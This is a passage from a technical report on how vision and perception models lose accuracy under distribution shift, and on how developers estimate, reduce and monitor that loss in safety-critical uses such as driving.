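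The full theorem adds a term for sampling error that grows with the VC dimension. For the paper's linear model, which has a VC dimension of 1,601, reducing that term to five percentage points would take about 420 million unlabelled reviews from each setting. The dataset had between 5,000 and 6,000 per product type. The paper presents the bound as a guide to what matters, and its experiments found that more distant sources led to higher target error.

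### Importance weighting

If a developer knows how the mixture has changed, the old test set can still give a valid estimate. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each test image by

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

which is how much more common that kind of image is in operation than in the test. In the fog example, each fog image gets a weight of 10%/1% = 10, and each clear image gets 90%/99%, or about 0.91. The weighted error is

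0.99 × 0.91 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10 × 5% = 0.59%

This is the correct figure for the coast, and it took no new labels.

The estimate is less precise, however, because a test set of 10,000 images would contain only 100 fog images and about five fog errors, each counted ten times. The 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.43 percentage points, compared with ±0.15 for 10,000 newly labelled images from the coast.

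*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets out when weighting is valid. Under covariate shift, every input that occurs in the target must also be possible in the source. Under label shift, the weights are P_T(y)/P_S(y) instead. Developers have to estimate the weights in both cases. Estimating P(x) for whole images is very hard because it covers every possible combination of pixels, but label frequencies are easier to estimate.

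Suppose a classifier labels each person as a cyclist or a pedestrian. In the test, 10% of people were cyclists. The classifier recognised 90% of the cyclists and mistook 5% of the pedestrians for cyclists, so its error was 5.5%. In operation, it reports a cyclist 30.5% of the time. If label shift is the cause and the true share of cyclists is q, then

0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.305

which gives q = 30% and an error of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5%.

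The developer could instead assume covariate shift, treating the classifier's report as the input x. Each kind of report is then as reliable as it was in the test, where a third of "cyclist" reports and 1.2% of "pedestrian" reports were wrong. The error comes to 0.305 × 33.3% + 0.695 × 1.2%, or about 11%. The two calculations use the same observations and differ only in their assumption. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can give the right answer in both cases.

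Weighting fails for inputs that the test data never contained. If no test image shows fog, P_S is zero for fog and the ratio is undefined. Every clear image gets a weight of 0.9, and the weighted error is 0.09%, which is lower than the original test error and far below the true 0.59%. The weights average 0.9 instead of 1, which shows that a tenth of the inputs met in operation are of a kind missing from the test data. But developers often rescale estimated weights to average 1, which hides this gap.

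Weighting the training data is also risky. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show that weighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the available data give no way to tell the two tasks apart.

### Arbitrary and bounded shifts

These difficulties arise because labelled source data and unlabelled images from a new (target) setting do not determine a model's accuracy there. Two worlds could have identical data of both kinds, yet the model's answers on the new images could all be correct in one world and all wrong in the other. Any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary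 classifier's target accuracy without further assumptions that fix P(y|x) in the target.

The argument is sound, but it applies to arbitrary shifts. A developer who can limit the shift can recover a guarantee. Distributionally robust methods do this by specifying a set U of possible operating distributions and calculating the highest error over the whole set:

worst-case error = max E_Q(f), over all distributions Q in U

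Training can minimise this quantity in place of the average error. The resulting guarantee depends heavily on how much the developer is willing to assume. For the fog detector, with its test error of 0.149%, four possible assumptions give these limits:

| Assumption about operation | Limit on error |
|---|---|
| Only the share of fog changes, and it is at most 10% | 0.59% |
| No kind of input becomes more than ten times as common | 1.49% |
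| Only the share of fog changes, by any amount | 5% |
| At most 9% of cases give way to others of any kind | 9.1% |

The first three limits require the correct answers to stay the same. The last one still holds for unseen inputs and even redesigned signs, because it counts every replaced case as an error. Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, with a larger allowance for the shift and a separate term for changed answers. They set it aside partly because nobody can accurately estimate this kind of difference from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

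Mathematics permits performance guarantees when the data change, but the developer has to justify the assumed limits on that change with other evidence. Weather records can support a claim about the share of foggy scenes. Evidence that at most 9% of road scenes will be new is much harder to find, and 9% would be far too many for a braking system. If the system can tolerate errors on only 0.03% of images, the share of new cases also has to be below 0.03%.

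*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends that developers first state how they assume the old and new settings are related. If they cannot verify that relation, they need labelled data from the new setting. Testing on such data is the most direct remedy because it requires no assumption about the shift, but the result holds only until conditions change again.

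### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled data. The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. This tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift in the data, because models often still assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

Garg and colleagues proposed using a confidence threshold instead. If a model gets 5% of validation images wrong, the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of all validation images fall below it. If 12% of images in the new setting fall below the same threshold, the estimated error is 12%. On several standard image and text collections with corrupted or newly gathered data, the estimates were typically within six percentage points of the true accuracy. They were off by 7 to 18 points on average when familiar classes contained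 new subgroups, such as breeds of dog absent from training.

For safety, it matters whether an accuracy estimate is too high or too low. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025; here short for "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy") reports how often various methods avoided overstating accuracy. The threshold method did so in 29% of cases. A more cautious approach trains a second classifier to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The amount of disagreement is used as an estimate of the worst plausible error. An earlier version of this approach avoided overstatement in 99% of cases, but its estimates were off by 15 points on average. Mishra and Liu's refinement reduced the average error to 12 points and avoided overstatement in 93% of cases. For models trained to make old and new data look alike, both versions avoided overstatement only about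 three-quarters of the time. Both also assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed.

Radar at sea provides a test under conditions that change by the hour, because waves produce echoes that can hide a target. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings made in less than three days by one radar on the Chinese coast. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated the error of each on the other 70. When mild and severe failures were given equal weight, the threshold method's estimates were off by 27 points on average and those from importance weighting by 32. Both methods underestimated the error most when the detector was performing badly, which is when a warning is most needed.

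Their own method was off by only 2 points. It compares the detector's mix of answers with the mix of correct answers in its development data. Suppose 20% of the development examples contained a ship and the detector now reports ships in 5%. If the true share is still 20%, at least 15% of its answers must be wrong. But if most of the ships have left, the detector may be right every time, and the method will still report an error of about 15%. The method's accuracy therefore depends on class proportions staying roughly constant, which is a reasonable assumption for three days at one site but much less so for a car that drives from a motorway into a city.

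Other methods are designed for object detectors. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compare a detector's final boxes with the overlapping candidates it discarded. They then estimate accuracy from this comparison, using a formula fitted to artificially corrupted images with known labels. Such a formula may not work for other shifts. When Garg and colleagues fitted a formula for a different confidence-based method using familiar subgroups, its estimates for new subgroups were still 13 points off.

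*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a detector draws its boxes in the same places when each image is altered slightly. In tests that included driving images, the score agreed with standard label-based measures in over 90% of comparisons. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in every version of an image, there are no boxes for that person to compare, so the miss may not lower the score.

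## How much accuracy do vision models lose on new data, and does better training prevent it?

To measure how much accuracy models lose when the data changes, researchers collect new labelled images and test existing models on them. The mildest change they have tried is to build the same test set a second time with new images.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for both collections by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in a similar period. They showed these to paid online workers in grids of 48 and asked them to select every picture that belonged to a given category. They kept 10,000 pictures that workers had selected about as often as the originals. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000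 pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and two of the researchers labelled them.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points. Even the smallest drop matters for safety, because the error rate of the model that had it nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

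Chance explains about one point of the ImageNet drop, given 10,000 pictures. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had used the old test sets to choose between models for almost ten years, and had ended up with models that suited those particular pictures. Newer models had been through more of this tuning, so they should have lost more. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the ImageNet models,

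new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

so a one-point gain on the old test set was worth 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out a kind of over-tuning that costs every model the same amount.

The most likely remaining cause was a difference between the pictures. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, the team made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the pictures that workers had selected most often. It was 3.2 points lower for pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower for the matched set. The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

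Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the new pictures were matched to ImageNet's by selection rate. Recht and colleagues had estimated each picture's rate from as few as ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The Flickr candidates were probably harder to recognise than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a selection. The true rate of a candidate measured at 75% was therefore more likely to be below 75% than above it. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection rate was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

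Most of the loss therefore came from pictures that people also found slightly harder. This is reassuring about the models but less so about testing, because two teams followed the same procedure and the best model's error rate was 17% on one test set and 28% on the other, a difference about ten times the statistical margin of error.

### Odd angles, corrupted images and new places

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied the images by asking people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with random instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright, from the front and in rooms, whereas ObjectNet includes chairs lying on their backs and seen from above. Models' performance was 40–45% lower on ObjectNet's 50,000 images than on ImageNet, even though most of the objects were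 centred and in full view. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the test should have given models only the part of each image containing the object, not the whole cluttered scene. Some of the loss may therefore come from clutter.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the original ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption, a model's score is the sum of its error rates over the five levels, as a percentage of AlexNet's. AlexNet therefore scores 100, while ResNet-50, a widely used later network, averaged 76.7 across the corruptions. ResNet-50 made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images but only 55% as many on clean ones, so much of the progress on clean photographs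 had not carried over to corrupted ones.

Artificial snow is a crude substitute for a new place or a new camera, so Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. In one task, identifying land use in satellite images, a model trained on images from several continents was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa.

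WILDS is not a fair sample of real shifts, because Koh and colleagues kept only those that substantially reduced performance. For example, they rejected object recognition across locations in BDD100K, a collection of driving images, because they found no appreciable drop. By contrast, the pedestrian detectors described earlier did badly on a different data set. One possible reason is that places within one data set often share cameras and labelling rules, which differ between data sets. A move to another city may matter less than a change of camera, but a developer has to test both.

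### Shortcuts

Models often fail on new data because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the development data but not elsewhere. The best-documented case comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

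Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from one training site, Mount Sinai, and 1.2% of those from the other, NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would score 0.861.

Networks can easily apply such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would probably not have helped, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

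The joint network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, both lower than its 0.815 in Indiana. The fall from 0.931 therefore has less to do with Indiana than with the first test, where telling the hospitals apart raised the network's score.

Shortcuts also seem to harm performance on new data. Zech and colleagues drew five training samples of 20,000 patients, half from each site. The samples had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the two sites.

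| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sites | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks' ranking by performance in Indiana was exactly the reverse of their ranking at the sites that supplied their training data, but the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

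A hospital cannot avoid the problem by using only its own data. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department had scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department in every test image. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, the second of which ran almost a year later into the COVID-19 pandemic. A COVID-19 classifier trained on data from the first set scored 0.76 on that set and 0.67 on the second. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that COVID-19 models were accurate on images from sources they had trained on and poor on others. They point to differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning.

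A random held-out test cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the held-out images too. The developer needs test images from at least one site, and preferably several, that supplied none of the development data.

### Same recipe, different model

Even without a shortcut that raises the test score, the data may not determine which features a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

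"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment in which ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet 50 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. The experiment also included 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. All 80 networks were tested on ObjectNet and on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets.

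| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 versions had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but on pixelated ones, the range within two standard deviations of the average accuracy was about 15% to 24%. A version's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. On ObjectNet, the versions had similar accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers for half the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

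D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a model for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions on images from four types of retinal camera and tested them on a fifth. The versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions gave probability estimates that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth. A hospital that bought a new camera could therefore get good or bad results depending on a random number used in training.

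A test result on shifted data therefore applies only to the network that was tested, and the developer has to repeat the test after every retraining, even if the data and code are the same. The developer can also train several versions and choose the one that does best on labelled images from a new setting, as long as other images from that setting are set aside for the final accuracy estimate.

### When a held-out score predicts accuracy elsewhere

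Recht and colleagues found that a model's score on the old test set closely predicted its score on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under many other shifts. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes with a standard statistical transformation, the points for many shifts fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for the rebuilt ImageNet, 98.4% for satellite images from later years, and 99.0% for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog.

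A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each network has a skill s, and the network is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the new pictures are harder on average but just as varied, μ rises and every network moves down by the same amount on the scale of Φ⁻¹. The network ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% on the rebuilt ImageNet, which is a move of 0.34 on that scale. The same move would take AlexNet from 56.5% to 42.9%, and it actually scored 44.0%. It would take the best network from 82.9% to 72.8%, and it scored 72.2%. So a single number describes the whole shift quite well.

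Under the model, one kind of skill is enough for both test sets. Miller and colleagues found several shifts where this fails. For tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracies on the two test sets did not follow a line. Among networks that found tumours with 95% accuracy in slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. For wildlife photographs from new camera sites, the line explained 88% of the variation among networks first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those that were not.

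Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs. This fits their theory, which predicts a line if the shift does not favour some models' features over others'.

Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. The five pneumonia networks in the table above show the same pattern, although they also differed in their training data.

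These findings are compatible with underspecification. Miller's lines are fitted to models whose held-out scores differ by tens of points, while the scores of D'Amour's networks differ by a fraction of a point. A network that scores 80% on the held-out test will usually also do better on other data than one that scores 70%, but the test is little help in choosing between two networks that both score 76%.

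For a safety argument, the line has two further limits. Fitting it requires labelled images from the new setting and several models to test on them. Also, the models in these experiments made errors on at least one or two images in a hundred. A braking system needs far lower error rates, and there is no evidence that the line holds at those rates.

### Augmentation and domain generalisation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops, mirror images and recoloured versions. If the label stays the same while the colour changes, the network learns not to rely on colour. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. It helps when the removed features happen to be the ones that will change in operation.

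The benefit of training on altered images is quite specific. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types. Koh and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which training with artificial blur improved performance on photographs with real blur. They also cite a method that helped on a standard image collection but consistently worsened performance on satellite images. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation significantly reduced the spread between networks at the new hospital but did not eliminate it.

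Domain-generalisation methods use training data from several known settings, or domains, to find what stays the same across them, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one. Some make the network's internal features statistically similar in every domain. Others give more weight to the domain with the highest error, or look for features that relate to the correct answer in the same way in every domain.

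By 2020, researchers had published dozens of these methods, usually reporting better results than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were unfair, so they built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image collections. One contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another has wildlife pictures from different camera sites. In each run they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same network, the same augmentation and the same number of attempts to find good settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

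Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden domains. The best of eight specialised methods reached 67.2%, and four of the eight scored at least half a point below ordinary training. Ordinary training also beat the best published results by between 0.8 and 2 points on the four collections the researchers compared. The researchers attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, all of which also improve accuracy on familiar data.

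Choosing settings is also difficult, because a developer who has no images from the new domain cannot check which settings work there. In one of the collections, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in the training domains, but the relationship is different in the hidden one. When the researchers chose settings on familiar data, ordinary training and a method designed for this problem both scored about 52%, little better than chance. When they chose settings on images from the hidden domain, the specialised method scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. In this test, the specialised method needed labelled data from the new domain to outperform ordinary training.

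DomainBed leaves open the possibility that such a method could succeed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that each method relies on an assumption about what stays constant, which nobody can test in advance. They also question whether it makes sense to expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when a developer who needed it to do so could label a few cartoons.

### Pretraining on large collections

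Since about 2021, the main hope for preventing accuracy loss on new data has been foundation models, large networks that a developer trains once on a very broad collection of data and then adapts to many tasks. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Meta's DINO models learned from pictures alone by producing similar numerical descriptions of altered copies of the same image.

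BiT, which was pretrained on 300 million images before training on ImageNet, scored twice as high as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and five times as high on images with severe motion blur or changed contrast. On ImageNet itself, it scored only ten points higher. BiT is also a much larger network, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. It still lost about a third of its accuracy under severe pixelation.

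Miller and colleagues trained networks on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. More images of the same kind raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but did not change the linear relation between the two. Pretraining on ImageNet did change it for wildlife photographs, though not for satellite images. They suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a wildlife camera points in a new direction. This variety would help little with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

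CLIP partly fits this explanation. Miller and colleagues used two CLIP models to classify CIFAR-10 pictures directly from the names of the categories. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the models did slightly better than the line predicted from their scores on the original. Networks trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's training set, did even better by this measure when applied to CIFAR-10 without further training, so the amount of training data alone does not explain the result. The models also differ in network and training method, so these comparisons support the case for variety but do not settle it.

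Adapting a foundation model can reduce its advantage. Miller and colleagues cite related research in which further training on a specific task raised a model's accuracy but moved the model back towards the line for ordinary models. This is a problem for developers of pedestrian detectors, who have to adapt a general model to their own cameras and labels.

More recent tests find that the losses are still large. *PoseBench* (2026) measures how well a model's internal description of an image can be used to find objects in a matching pose, with 1 as a perfect ranking. All the families did worse on real images than on clean templates:

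| Model family | Templates | Real images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 | 21.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 | 24.1% |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 | 29.8% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 0.841 | 0.571 | 32.1% |
| DeiT III | 0.879 | 0.524 | 40.4% |

The way a model is trained appears to affect how much accuracy it loses, since the two DINO families lost less than CLIP. The newer DINOv3 lost slightly more than its predecessor, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In a different test, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found DINOv3 the most reliable when the camera moved to a new viewpoint, followed by the older DINO models.

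*PoseBench* also shows that a small drop in score does not always mean a model is robust. When other objects hid most of the target, DeiT III's score barely fell, but it was already low and had little room to fall. Tests that use no labels can mislead in a similar way. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how much a model's description of an image changes after processing such as JPEG compression, but a description that stays the same may still be wrong.

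Some gaps that looked fundamental have narrowed. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people and models on computer-drawn objects turned to odd angles on blank backgrounds. Researchers had chosen half of the images because they fooled a network. On the other half, which gives a fairer comparison, people were right almost every time and the best vision-only network was right 82% of the time. Most models that combine vision and language also fell well short of people, but Google's Gemini did not. Current methods can therefore overcome a particular shift, but success with isolated objects is weak evidence that a model will recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain.

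### Bad weather and generated scenes

Weather is the shift that matters most to many driving systems, but its effect is hard to isolate. If the training data contain some rain, a detector may do well in rain only because it has seen enough of it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) therefore leaves bad weather out of the training data and compares how much performance different detectors lose in each condition. This isolates the effect of unfamiliar weather, but it is harsher than normal practice, because a developer whose ODD includes rain would train on rain.

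*RealWeather* (2026) calls collecting and labelling driving data in extreme weather prohibitively expensive, and offers a generator that turns a video of a clear day into one with bad weather, or the reverse. The generator is meant to keep the traffic and the layout of the scene unchanged, so in principle the developer can reuse the original labels, and one labelled drive could supply training data for several kinds of weather. The labels are only right if the generator does leave everything in place. If it adds so much fog that nobody could see a distant pedestrian, the video is still labelled as showing a person there. The generator could also remove the fog around the pedestrian, which would make the task too easy.

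Studies that report better perception from training on generated scenes often make an unfair comparison. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that developers usually train a model on generated data and then on real data, which takes twice as many passes through the data as training on real data alone. When the researchers gave the real-data model the same number of passes, the benefit of the generated data became negligible, because much of the reported gain had come from longer training.

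The same paper presents a more selective method, Dream4Drive, which edits real driving videos to show rare situations and adds a small number of them to the training data. With generated samples making up less than 2% of the data, it improved detection and tracking at every training length the researchers compared. The two results suggest that generated data helps when it supplies something the real data lacks, and that more ordinary street scenes add very little.

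Testing whether better training helps in rare conditions requires real examples of those conditions, which are scarce even for researchers. *FrozenDrive* (2026) generates night and rain scenes from text descriptions and trains a driving model's perception on them for 20 additional passes. Its developers tested the result on 12 real scenes for each condition, selected from the public driving data set nuScenes. Twelve scenes are enough to notice a large improvement, but they are weak evidence for a safety claim. Even a model that handled all 12 perfectly could, at 95% confidence, still fail in up to 22% of such scenes.

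If this gap were filled with generated test scenes as well, the test would share the generator's blind spots with the training data. If the generator learned from videos that never showed spray from a lorry at night, neither set will contain any, and the detector can pass every test without being trained or tested on it.

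## Can a system recognise inputs it cannot be trusted with?

If developers cannot show that a perception model handles every input, they can try to keep the system from acting on inputs the model handles badly. A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a fallback when the model should not be trusted, such as slowing down, relying on another sensor or handing control to a person. If the monitor were perfect, the model's errors would reduce the system's availability but not its safety.

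*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups monitors by whether they examine the operating conditions, the input, or the values that the model computes from the input. On a foggy approach to a runway, for example, the first kind can detect the fog with a visibility sensor, the second can detect unusually low contrast in the image, and the third can detect that the corners the model predicts do not form a possible runway.

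### Monitoring the operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions with written limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such conditions for an automated valet parking system. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and fog falls into the worst of five classes when visibility drops below 60 m. Engineers can check these rules by reading them, which they cannot do with a neural network.

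Rules learned from data need more care. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refined their limits automatically from simulated runs. One of the resulting rules, for fast driving in heavy rain, permits operation only when visibility is below 2.6 km. That makes no physical sense, so an engineer would have to correct it.

Some ODD limits are hard to monitor. SMIRK's ODD allows at most one pedestrian, but if the car counts pedestrians with the same detector that the monitor is meant to guard, the monitor will not register a second pedestrian that the detector misses. An ODD monitor also would not flag the rare European traffic sign described earlier, because the sign is inside the ODD even though it is poorly represented in the model's training data.

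### Softmax confidence

The simplest sign of unfamiliarity is low confidence. A classifier gives each class a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into percentages:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and post are 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so "pedestrian" gets 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%. A monitor might trigger the fallback whenever the highest percentage is below 90%.

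These percentages only compare the known classes with one another. If a kangaroo produces scores of −5, −9 and −10, all three classes fit badly, but "pedestrian" still gets 97.6% because the percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. Training adds to the problem because, even after a network classifies every training image correctly, it can reduce its loss further by widening those differences, which pushes its confidence towards 100%.

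The energy score, log Σ exp(zⱼ), keeps the information that softmax discards. It is about 5 for the pedestrian and −5 for the kangaroo, but an unfamiliar object can also produce high scores. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five methods, including softmax confidence and the energy score. Softmax confidence did best overall, although no method was best for every data set and model. Confidence can therefore be useful for ranking images even when it is wrong as a probability.

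### Distance in feature space

Just before its final answer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. A distance monitor checks whether a new image's features resemble those of the training images:

1. The developer runs the training images through the network and stores their features.
2. For each class, the developer calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together.
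3. For a new image with features z, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance to each class, D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).
4. If even the smallest distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor triggers the fallback. Developers often choose the threshold so that 95% of familiar held-out images pass.

The covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, and an image differs from the class mean by 3 in the first and by 4 in the second. The distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature.

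The method works only if unfamiliar objects have unfamiliar features. Hodge and colleagues point out that two objects with different meanings may share a texture or shape. A network that never learned to tell a person lying down from a sack may give both nearly the same features, and the distance will then be small for both.

A distance also doesn't explain why an alarm was raised. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such an explanation for a model that locates the four corners of a runway, partly because EASA asks in its guidance for monitoring of a model's internal representation. The model divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The researchers broke down each patch's description into eight components, which they call atoms, drawn from a shared set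 of 512.

Their images came from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite or aerial imagery. They classed the half of the atoms whose frequency varied least between the four sources as content, and the other half as style. The content atoms they inspected responded to runway markings, edges and horizons, while the style atoms responded to features such as one source's textures. The part of the model that outputs the corners placed 82% of its weight on content atoms.

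They then built a monitor that accepts an image if enough of the right atoms are active. Using only 34 atoms, it had an AUC of 0.96 for distinguishing image crops that contained the runway from crops that left out all four corners. Detecting a corner prediction that is a few pixels off is much harder, and the researchers say that errors of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres. The share of weight on content atoms is also weak evidence of a good model. That share was 80% in a version trained without pretraining, yet its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the pretrained model.

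### Ensembles

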